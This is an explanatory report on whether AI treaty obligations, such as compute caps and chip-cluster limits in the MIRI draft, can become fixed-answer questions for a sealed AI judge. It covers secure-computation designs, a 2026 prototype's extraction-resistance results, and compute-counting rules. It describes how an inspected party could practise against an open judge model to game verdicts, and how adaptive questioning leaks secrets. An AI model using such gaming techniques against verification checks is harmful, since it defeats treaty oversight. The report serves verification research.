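# Which AI treaty obligations can be turned into questions a sealed AI judge can answer

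## What a sealed AI judge is and what it would be asked

A sealed AI judge is an AI model that examines secret material in an isolated environment and may release only an answer from a pre-agreed list. It has been proposed as a way to check compliance with rules on AI when one side needs assurance about work that the other side keeps secret. The state or company that wants the assurance is called the inspecting party, and the one whose activity it wants to check is called the inspected party.

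The proof that a company trained a model within the rules is in its training code, logs, data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves). These are among the most valuable things the company owns, because a competitor who reads the code learns its methods and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company may not have the right to show some of the material, since training data can include health records, bank records or classified documents. The company will therefore not open its files to inspectors, who have no good reason to accept its word that it followed the rules.

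Arms control inspectors faced the same problem with nuclear warheads, whose owners would not reveal the design. The solution was an information barrier, a device or procedure that withholds the measurements of something secret and shows inspectors only one agreed answer, such as a green or red light.

A sealed AI judge is an information barrier that uses an AI model as its measuring instrument. The inspected party assembles an evidence file, which contains the code, logs, data, weights and declarations that the judge receives for one verdict. Both sides agree in advance on a verdict question, which is a compliance question with a short list of permitted answers. Much of the protection for the inspected party's secrets comes from keeping that list short, because one of k possible answers carries at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes or no reveals at most one bit, and a choice among three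 answers about 1.6. Twenty questions with three possible answers each reveal at most 32 bits, which is very little compared with a body of training code. A well-chosen series of questions could still reveal a valuable fact, such as whether a developer uses a particular technique, so the parties would have to agree on the number of questions as well as their wording.

### Trusted Capable Model Environments

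*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, offers a general design for such a judge. It argues that a capable model could act as a trusted third party, a neutral person to whom two sides that distrust each other could each show their private documents. It calls this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The formal set-up comes from secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography in which parties with private inputs x₁, …, xₙ compute an agreed function y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), such that y is correct and nobody learns anything about anyone else's input. In the treaty case, the private input is the evidence file, F is the verdict question and y is the verdict.

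The parties first agree on a model and a prompt, the written instruction that contains the question. They then restrict the type and format of the inputs and list the permitted outputs. A filter stops any other output from leaving the environment. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. The model is Gemma, an open model from Google, and the prompt is to output "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. A and B must be 32-bit integers, and those two words are the only permitted outputs. Each side needs a way to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are actually in use.

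The model must also keep no memory between inspections. If it did, a later user might extract secrets from it, and earlier cases could affect later verdicts. Operators can reset the model after every run or use hardware that cannot retain data between runs. The researchers describe a thought experiment in which the model is built as a physical chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints, give it only memory that a hardware mechanism erases, and place it in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. The chip can output only a number from 1 to 10.

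One proposed application is close to treaty verification. A regulator wants to know whether a business keeps its promises about customer data, for example that it stores no passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. The two agree on a model and a prompt and hard-code both, along with the output template. The model has read-only access to the system's code and database. The prompt instructs it to output YES only if the business stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. YES and NO are the only permitted outputs, and a YES goes to both the regulator and the business.

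The wording of that prompt differs from the promise. Whether a database holds unencrypted passwords is a formal criterion, because a fixed procedure can apply it without interpretation, as with a count, a list match or a numerical limit. Whether a way of storing data "would endanger" customers is a judgment-based criterion, because applying it requires interpretation and two competent experts could disagree. The example also lacks an answer for uncertain cases. A NO covers both a business whose system the model found to be sound and one whose files contained too little information to tell. A treaty would probably need a third permitted answer, undetermined, for cases in which the evidence or the rule does not settle the question.

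Cryptographers already have methods that give mathematical proofs of correctness and privacy, and these are likely to be more efficient for small, well-structured questions. But someone must first express the question as a circuit of elementary logical steps, which is not feasible for a question in ordinary language about a large codebase. A model can handle such a question, but with weaker guarantees. Shumailov and colleagues concede that nobody can fully prove such a system correct, because ordinary language does not map precisely onto a mathematical function. The model they tried did poorly even at checking the colouring of a graph.

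They also point out that both sides can examine an open model, but an adversary can then practise against it offline. Under a treaty, an inspected party with its own copy of the judge could test different presentations of the same evidence until one produced the answer it wanted.

### The 2026 prototype

The Google proposal left open how to build such a system. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe a working version they built at the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo. It runs language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, inside a trusted execution environment, which is a protected region of a machine that other software there cannot read. They ran it on an Intel server with one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip.

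The environment computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model's weights, each private input and the output, and signs the set of hashes. An outsider can then confirm that a given model produced a given output from a given input, without seeing the input. Under a treaty, the inspecting party could use this to check that the agreed judge had run on the same file the inspected party had committed to.

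Unlike a sealed judge, the prototype releases free text, so Duddu and He had to keep the wording from revealing secrets. They trained the models to resist extraction attempts and added a separate model that monitors every output and rewrites any it flags. They tested the system on answering questions about a private document, finding the categories that several private collections share, and answering questions from a private database. The table gives the range across their three models. The accuracy score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. Leakage is the share of outputs in response to attack queries that disclosed a protected item, directly or in paraphrase.

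| Task | Accuracy, bare model | Accuracy, full system | Leakage, bare model | Leakage, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Shared categories | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Questions on a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

Sealing and signing took little time. In the document task, a model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per query, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite, when needed, added another 29.4 seconds. The hardware signatures added about 0.1% to the running time.

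Large bodies of evidence are more of a problem. In the database task, the system reads every record in a fixed order so that an observer cannot tell from the access pattern which records mattered. This cut an observer's success at guessing the relevant record from 63 percent to 5 percent, but the processing required rises in proportion to the number of records, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical for more than 100,000. The logs of a large training run could well contain more records than that.

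The leakage figures are lower bounds, since Duddu and He counted only the secrets that an automatic detector had already marked. They matter less for a sealed judge, because an output filter that passes only YES, NO or undetermined would block a stray name or a paraphrase. The accuracy figures are harder to apply to a sealed judge, because they come from small models doing general reading tasks, none of which was a compliance check. The prototype is decent evidence that people can build the sealed environment, but hardly any evidence about whether its verdicts would be right.

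A hash proves that nobody altered a file after its owner submitted it, but not that the file is a true record of what ran on the owner's machines. Duddu and He also leave aside side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Both problems are serious, but they are separate from which obligations a judge could decide. The rest of this report assumes that the evidence file is authentic and that the seal holds.

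### The state of international rules

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on AI development that could supply the obligations. At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work out a common framework within a year. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the closing declaration is a political appeal and not an agreement. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an extension to 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The Dutch government labelled the Paris Declaration of 10 November a "diplomatic statement" when it published the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

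The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closer, since it is a treaty in form. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it probably would not cap anyone's training even once in force.

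The United States and China have not agreed to any such limit in writing, and a limit would mean little without them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from their talks includes this understanding, which covers the use of AI but not its development. Trump has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

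### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full, detailed draft agreement with commentary. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, restrict research that advances toward superintelligence, and monitor large clusters of AI chips. The paper describes many of its numbers as guesses and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement is missing.

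The draft's rules on training rely on human inspectors. Above a certain scale, a state must report a training run before it starts and give the coalition's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors at the facility representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They also check the code against a technique whitelist, which lists the only training methods permitted above that scale. For the chips themselves, the draft lists methods that include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared workloads.

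Neither set of rules gives a role to an AI judge. The closest provision lets the technical body review code and data on site or "through secure mechanisms" that it has approved. This clause might be read to include a sealed judge, though Scher and colleagues do not propose one there. They do list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the agreement's risks, and a sealed judge is meant to reduce that risk.

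Using the draft as an example therefore means taking a check that it assigns to inspectors and asking whether a judge could do it. One obvious candidate for a verdict question is whether training code uses only techniques on the whitelist. Another is whether a training run stays within the draft's limits on scale. The draft measures scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps developers count to measure training compute, and prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion such operations per second in the common half-precision format, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day at full speed.

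The compute total is all the FLOP that a counting rule attributes to one training run or model, and the verdict question is whether that total exceeds the limit. Even this question can't always be answered yes or no, because measurement error makes either answer unreliable within a band around the limit, called the margin. If the count may be off by ten percent in either direction, a measured total at 95 percent of the limit falls inside the margin, and the judge should return "undetermined".

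Other parts of the draft contain nothing to count. Its definition of dangerous AI activities covers those that "substantially increase the risk" of someone creating a superintelligence. The draft gives no unit for that risk and no numerical threshold for a substantial increase, so a judge asked to apply this definition would have to supply both.

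## How to test whether a treaty clause can become a verdict question

Treaty clauses are rarely written as questions with a fixed list of answers. To turn a clause into such a question, negotiators have to split it into parts, check whether a sealed AI judge would have the evidence to decide each part, and rewrite the parts that fail or give them to someone else. Nuclear weapons laboratories did similar work from the 1990s, when they looked for a way to confirm that a closed container held a warhead without revealing the warhead's design.

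### How inspectors replaced "is this a warhead?"

US–Russian treaties have largely avoided that question. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain that inspectors count missile silos, submarines and bombers, each of which stands for an agreed number of warheads. A future treaty might limit all warheads, including those in storage, and inspectors would then have to examine individual objects.

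The laboratories replaced the question with attributes, which are measurable properties that few objects other than warheads would have in combination. Russian scientists, with support from two American laboratories, designed a system that checked three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kg, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapon-grade material. In August 2000 American experts showed Russian officials a similar system at Los Alamos that tested six attributes of plutonium and displayed only yes or no.

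This made the problem manageable because the parties could test the instrument on an unclassified piece of plutonium and had no secret reference data to store. A threshold also hides the true value, since a yes to "more than 2 kg" does not reveal whether the object contains 3 kg or 6 kg.

But the attributes describe plutonium, while the treaty covers warheads, so three kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in a storage can would pass all three tests. Attributes also cannot identify the type of weapon, and according to Yan and Glaser they are generally considered easier to cheat than templates. A template system compares an object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead, but someone has to guard the recording and make sure the reference warhead was genuine.

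A threshold far from the true value protects the secret but no longer singles out warheads, as Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) point out in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*. At least one programme considered a threshold of only 500 g of plutonium, and Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that its designers may have chosen such a low figure because undeclared shielding would make the instrument read too low. Shielding can also make it impossible to answer yes or no from the measurement. If the instrument detects a lot of lead and no plutonium, the container may hold no plutonium, or it may hold plutonium behind the lead.

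Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a similar warning about AI rules. Even if inspectors proved that a developer stayed below a limit on training operations, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger. Every rewritten question therefore needs to be compared with the original clause to see which violations it would miss.

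### Five questions for each element

To test an AI clause, negotiators first split it into elements, each a single condition that can be true or false independently of the others. They note whether the clause joins the elements with "and" or "or", then ask five questions about each element.

1. **Does the evidence file contain the fact?** Training code shows which methods a developer used in a particular run. It contains nothing about a run on other machines.
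2. **Does every term have a definition?** The MIRI draft limits clusters of "AI chips", but leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written.
3. **Can error straddle the limit?** A count of chips from a complete list is exact, while an estimate from a building's power use may come out on either side of the limit.
4. **Does the answer need a forecast, an intention or a counterfactual?** A file records what happened. It may contain hints about what someone wanted, what will happen, or what would have happened otherwise, but it seldom settles any of them.
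5. **What does the answer itself reveal?** One bit can be enough to disclose a trade secret.

An element that fails one of these questions may still be usable. Article V of the draft prohibits states from splitting up groups of chips "to evade this requirement", which makes the violation depend on intention. The same sentence refers to a group that "would have been classified" as large enough to monitor if it had not been split, which is a counterfactual. But the draft also requires states to obtain approval before moving any AI chips. The parties could therefore ask whether every reduction in the size of a registered group matches an approved transfer, which a program can check by comparing two lists. This check would also flag innocent paperwork errors, so the parties would need to decide whether those count as violations.

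A presumption is another way to remove intention from a question. Scher and colleagues use one in their definition of artificial superintelligence. If AI development breaks the draft's training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that its aim is to create superintelligence. An inspecting party then has to prove only that the development broke the limits and was not authorised. This makes the clause easier to apply, but it treats a careless developer like a deliberate one.

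### Code, model or people

Once an element has a usable form, the parties have to decide whether code, a model or people should answer it. Ordinary code should check formal criteria when the evidence is already in lists and numbers. A model is useful for reading documents, code or logs with no fixed format. People have to define the terms, settle questions of intention, and investigate facts outside the file.

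One could give everything to the model, since it can read numbers as well as prose. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash on an exact question, the graph-colouring problem. They generated 1,000 random graphs, which are networks of points with lines between some of them. Each graph had 5 to 25 points, and the model received a proposed colouring of it in three colours. The model had to output YES if no line joined two points of the same colour and NO otherwise, and the prompt prohibited it from writing code.

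Its accuracy was 35 percent. Of the colourings it approved, 83 percent were correct (its precision), but it approved only 14 percent of the correct ones (its recall). These figures imply that about 73 percent of the colourings were correct, so a program that always printed YES would have been roughly twice as accurate. The low recall is the most worrying result for a treaty, because if YES meant "compliant", a judge with this record would have rejected 86 percent of the parties that had followed the rule.

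The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It numbers the colours 1 to 3, but its sample colouring uses 0, 1 and 2, so a model that applied the numbering strictly could have rejected valid colourings. Shumailov and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Gemini-1.5-Flash was a lightweight model even then, and models have since become much better at mathematics and programming, so its score is a poor guide to how a current model would do. But the case for using code on exact questions doesn't depend on that score. To check a colouring, a program compares the colours at the two ends of every line, which for 25 points takes at most 300 comparisons. Engineers from both sides can read the program and confirm that it is correct for every possible graph. For a model, they have only an error rate from test cases, and an inspected party could practise against the model.

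Models can still help write the checking program. Shumailov and colleagues observed that models wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than they gave a correct answer themselves, and suggested combining models with conventional computing. Under a treaty, a model could draft the program during negotiations. Engineers from both sides would then review it and settle the final version before anyone submits evidence.

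Many elements need both a model and a program. If an inventory of chips exists only as invoices and emails, a model can extract the type and number of chips from each document and a program can add them up. The total is only as accurate as the extraction, so the parties need to test how often the model misreads an invoice.

### A worked example: the covered chip cluster

Article V of the MIRI draft requires states to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared and monitored facility. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one H100 chip, and sets the limit at 16. Scher and colleagues chose this figure partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the scale of training the draft prohibits.

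The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Splitting the definition exposes a problem, because "any set of AI chips", read literally, includes all the chips in a country, however far apart they are. Article V allows small groups of chips to remain unmonitored, so the drafters presumably meant only sets that meet at least one of the three conditions. The parties should correct this themselves and not leave it to a judge.

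On that reading, a cluster must meet one of the two size conditions and one of the three connection conditions. The table shows the result of applying the five questions to each element.

| Element | Problem | Possible question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity above 16 H100-equivalents | No precise definition of "AI chip" | Do the rated speeds of the listed chips add up to more than 15,824 trillion operations per second? | Code, using a list of chip types from the parties |
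| Memory above that of 16 H100s | Same | Does their memory add up to more than 1,280 GB? | Code |
| Physically co-located | No distance or boundary | Are the chips inside one site boundary? | Code, once people have defined a site |
| Links above 25 Gbit/s | Rated or actual speed? One direction or both? | Do the rated one-way speeds of the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s? | Code, after a model reads any network diagrams |
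| Networked to perform workloads together | No test for "together" | Did chips at different sites exchange data for the same computing job during the period? | Model, with "undetermined" as a permitted answer |

The two size elements are almost ready for use. Their main weakness is the chip definition, which may include hardware that someone "can" effectively repurpose for AI, a counterfactual test. A list of chip types with their rated speeds would remove the counterfactual, but new chips wouldn't be covered until the parties updated the list. Both size tests are necessary because a chip with the speed of an H100 and twice its memory counts as one unit by speed and two by memory, so nine such chips are well under the limit on speed but over the limit on memory.

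Rated speeds carry no measurement error, so any error comes from the inventory. Two servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which is not above the limit. The draft lists three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, so omitting one of the three from the inventory changes the verdict.

The phrase "networked to perform workloads together" is much harder, but it matters only when the chips are at different sites and the links between them run at 25 gigabits per second or less. The draft joins the three connection conditions with "or", so a group of 24 H100s in one building is a covered cluster whatever the phrase means.

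Suppose two laboratories have ten H100s each and a link of 1 gigabit per second. If they train a single model and exchange updates every hour, most people would agree that they perform a workload together. It's less clear whether they do if each laboratory runs its own copy of a finished model and a shared website sends customers to whichever laboratory is free. The question in the table would probably cover the first case and exclude the second, if the parties define "job". An owner could still record one training run as two separate jobs, so the element goes to a model, which can compare the code and data traffic at both sites without having to rely on the labels. The parties could also delete the phrase, but that would make it easier to spread training over several small groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues set their limits partly to hinder such training.

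Disclosure is not much of a problem for a declared cluster, because its owner already has to register the location, type and quantity of the chips and the links between them. The coalition's technical body can therefore run the calculation openly. A sealed judge would be more useful when an owner claims to be below the limit but refuses to show its machines, as a defence laboratory might. A "no" from the judge then reveals only that the group of chips is small or unconnected.

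### Why the judge cannot rule out an undeclared site

Article V applies to all covered clusters within a state, and no rewording would let a judge confirm "all" from the evidence a state submits. Two states could submit identical files describing ten compliant sites, while one of them hides an eleventh. The judge must give both the same verdict, so its answer to "Has the state declared every site?" will be wrong for one of them. A more capable model would not fix this, and neither would authenticating the files, because both may be authentic records of the ten sites they describe.

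Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish checking declared uses of computing power from checking that there are no undeclared ones. The history of nuclear inspections supports this distinction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments strengthened the system. The IAEA now analyses its own information and tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspected secret sites, which it then investigates.

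The search for hidden AI chips may be harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can still find most facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. A facility a hundredth of that size fits into a 12-metre container and looks like any other building services unit. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis and assumes no concealment. If a state hides its facilities, they do not think inspectors can rule out sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, far above the draft's limit of 16.

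A sealed judge can help with this search in a smaller way. If a state supplies confidential sales records, the judge can answer whether they list more chips than the state's register accounts for. A yes would give investigators a reason to look further, but a no would cover only the purchases in those records, which would not include smuggled chips. The verdict question should therefore be whether the declared sites comply, with the rest left to intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers.

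### Asking about part of a system

Sometimes an incomplete file is enough, because the parties can show that the missing part doesn't affect the answer. Under a ban on AI control of weapons, for example, inspectors might have to check that an armed drone cannot fire without a human decision. They would seem to need all of the drone's software, since an AI program anywhere in it might control the weapon. No military is likely to agree to share all of it.

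In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes dividing the drone into two kinds of subsystem. The owner opens the weapons subsystem to inspectors as a "verification zone". Fuel management, the operating system and other secret or irrelevant parts remain closed as "quarantine zones", and inspectors assume that each contains an AI. Every instruction to the weapons subsystem passes through a checkpoint, a short piece of software that accepts instructions only from authorised sources. Inspectors then check whether the weapons subsystem contains AI and whether an instruction to fire can reach it from a quarantine zone.

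These questions have yes-or-no answers that depend on code in the file. The method works because inspectors treat closed subsystems as AI, so an owner gains nothing by hiding an AI in one. A drone therefore fails the check if a closed subsystem can send the instruction to fire, even if that subsystem is harmless.

Mittelsteadt designed the method for human inspectors, who would remember what they saw. A sealed judge could in principle read the closed subsystems too, but the owner might still refuse to submit them, and a short checkpoint program is easier to analyse than a whole drone. Mittelsteadt also suggests a quicker inspection that looks only for AI chips in the weapons subsystem. That would miss an AI program running on an ordinary processor, which may be all a small drone needs.

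Many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way, so manufacturers would have to redesign them. The owner could also change the software after the inspection, although a hash of the approved code would let inspectors detect the change later. The parties also still have to define control. Mittelsteadt describes a checkpoint that lets a navigation AI send target coordinates but blocks its instructions to fire. A human would then fire the drone's weapon, but an AI may have chosen the target. The judge can confirm that the checkpoint works as described, but the negotiators have to decide whether the arrangement satisfies the ban.

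### Why the questions must be fixed in advance

A question can pass all these tests and still reveal too much if the inspecting party can choose the next question after seeing the answer. Suppose a developer's secret compute total is between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the inspecting party may ask ten times whether the total exceeds a number it chooses. It first asks about 10²³, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If the answer is yes, it next asks about 3.16 × 10²³. If that answer is no, it then asks about 1.78 × 10²³.

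Each answer halves the remaining range on the logarithmic scale. After n questions, the ratio of the highest possible value to the lowest is 10 to the power 2/2ⁿ. For ten questions this is 10^(2/1024), or about 1.0045, so the inspecting party knows the total to within about 0.5 percent. Ten bits from the judge are therefore enough to expose the secret, even though they fall well within a limit that might look cautious.

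The inspecting party learns far less if it has to name all ten thresholds beforehand than if it can choose each one after seeing the previous answer. Ten fixed thresholds divide the range into eleven intervals, while ten adaptive questions can distinguish 1,024. If the fixed thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the top of each interval is about 52 percent above the bottom.

Fixing the questions in advance is not enough if the inspected party will accept any question. Ten fixed questions about the binary digits of the total's logarithm would reveal as much as the adaptive search. The inspected party should therefore refuse questions about any threshold that is not in the treaty. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft has only one other limit, at 10²³ FLOP for additional training of existing models. An inspecting party that asks about 1.78 × 10²³ FLOP is seeking information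 it does not need to check compliance.

This restriction hampers inspectors, who often need to follow up an unexpected answer. The parties can allow for that by also agreeing on follow-up questions, using a decision tree that specifies which question follows each answer. The number of paths through the tree limits how much the inspecting party can learn. A tree with eight paths reveals at most three bits of information.

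The timing of verdicts can also leak information. If the judge answers the same question about a training run every day, the first yes reveals the day the run passed the limit. Anyone who knows when the run started can then estimate how fast the developer's machines are working. The agreement should therefore fix the dates of the verdicts along with the questions.

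## Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute is probably the easiest treaty obligation to turn into a verdict question. The compute total is a single number, developers already keep most of the records needed to calculate it, and a program can compare it with the limit. Scher and colleagues chose to limit operations partly because they are relatively easy to define and measure. They also note that numerical caps are common in international agreements and prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative terms. The answer doesn't reveal the compute total, just as checking plutonium against a threshold doesn't reveal the exact amount.

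But the total depends on a counting rule, which defines what operations belong to a training run or model. Two honest engineers using different rules can count the same work and get totals on opposite sides of a limit.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its initial training on large datasets, for example to make it follow instructions. The rules on reporting and approval apply to runs above 10²² FLOP. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same three thresholds. Under both versions, a report must contain at least the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the treaty's technical staff get supervised access to all data. The later version also requires the report to include all the training data.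 A judge would need that data to check how much of it a run used.

Other proposals allow much larger runs. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four prohibit training runs above a specific amount of compute: 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. Where these proposals also require licensing or monitoring of smaller runs, the requirement starts between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, but a 2025 proposal by Miotti and others sets the limit at 10²⁷. The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000, far more than any difference between counting rules. Once the parties agree on a limit, though, the counting rule determines whether runs close to it are judged to comply.

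### Two ways to calculate the total

One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. For most language models, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model first processes each token in a forward pass, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations, which brings the sum to six.

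The other method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Scher and colleagues use this method to estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. They assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.3 × 10¹²) = 9.66 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 3.4 percent below the MIRI draft's limit. On 1,024 H100s using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, the run would take 27.6 days, and the second method would give the same total. But if utilisation was really 42 percent, the same chips would have performed 1.014 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, and the developer would have broken the rule.

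A judge should use both methods because they rely on different evidence. The model's size and the number of tokens come from the code and data, while the chip time comes from the machines' logs. If the logged chip time is a third more than the declared run needs, the chips may have run inefficiently, or the developer may have left some training out of the declaration.

Inspectors can also apply the chip method to a whole data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of everything the chips did, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A data centre with 2,000 H100s has about 17.5 million chip-hours a year. At half their peak 16-bit speed, the chips need about 562,000 chip-hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the register has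 to account for roughly 97 percent of the year's chip-hours. The verdict question would be whether the unexplained hours exceed the agreed number. The parties would have to add up the unexplained hours across all sites, since ten data centres could each hide a tenth of a run. Scher and Thiergart also warn that checking the register by rerunning some of the declared work requires a data centre that both sides trust, which would be hard to provide.

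### How the counting rule changes the verdict

The table shows what happens to the 70-billion-parameter example when the rule adds one more item to the basic formula.

| Item added | Compute total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.66 × 10²³ | No |
| Attention | 1.003 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Double weight for 5 percent of operations, done in 32-bit numbers | 1.014 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 5 × 10²² FLOP for synthetic data or discarded trial runs | 1.016 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
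| Recomputing the whole forward pass | 1.288 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The basic formula leaves it out because the number of operations it takes depends on how much text the model reads at once. A model of this size might have 80 layers, each handling lists of 8,192 numbers. If it reads 4,096 tokens at a time, attention adds about 16 billion operations per token to the 420 billion in the formula. This 3.8 percent increase is enough to push the run over the limit.

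Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. This can raise the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight. The MIRI draft bases its measure on "the number of mathematical operations done", which would include the repeats. But recomputation doesn't make the model more capable, so there is a good case for leaving it out. The parties would then have to leave it out of the utilisation figure as well, or the two methods would give different totals.

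Number formats can change the total even when everyone agrees on which operations belong to the run. The MIRI draft counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, it counts double. An 8-bit operation still counts as one, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't let a developer run more operations. In the example, the total passes the limit if more than 3.5 percent of the operations use 32-bit numbers, which many developers use for steps that need more precision.

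Miotti sets the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this definition doesn't count 16-bit operations. If two 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, the example run comes to 4.83 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the limit.

The remaining item in the table is work that prepares for the final run, such as generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Generating text requires only a forward pass, so a model with 70 billion parameters can produce about 360 billion tokens with 5 × 10²² operations. A first attempt that the developer abandoned after about 5 percent of the run would use the same number of operations.

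The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including large searches in which a developer trains many trial versions to find good settings. It doesn't say whether the compute used for these trials should be added to that of the final run. If the results of one trial help with three later models, someone also has to decide which model's total should include that trial's compute.

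The parties could avoid that decision by counting a trial only if the final weights descend from it. A program can check this by tracing the saved versions of the model back to the start. Abandoned trials would not count, which seems reasonable because their weights are not in the final model. Synthetic data would need its own rule, since it affects the model without passing on any weights.

### The European Union's counting rules

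The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already address many of these questions. They explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and use 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as documentation or risk assessment, but may still sell the models. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

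According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all computing that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, including initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 5 × 10²² FLOP in the example would therefore count if the developer used it to generate synthetic data. It probably would not count if the developer used it on an abandoned attempt, since it would have updated only parameters that the developer discarded.

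The Commission does not appear to have amended these rules. In May 2026, its page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 text. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has answered common questions about compute thresholds, but those answers interpret the rules without changing them.

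Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the European Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP before publication. The Commission explains that its examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups, which it decided did not represent the models the Act should cover.

### Successive, merged and distilled models

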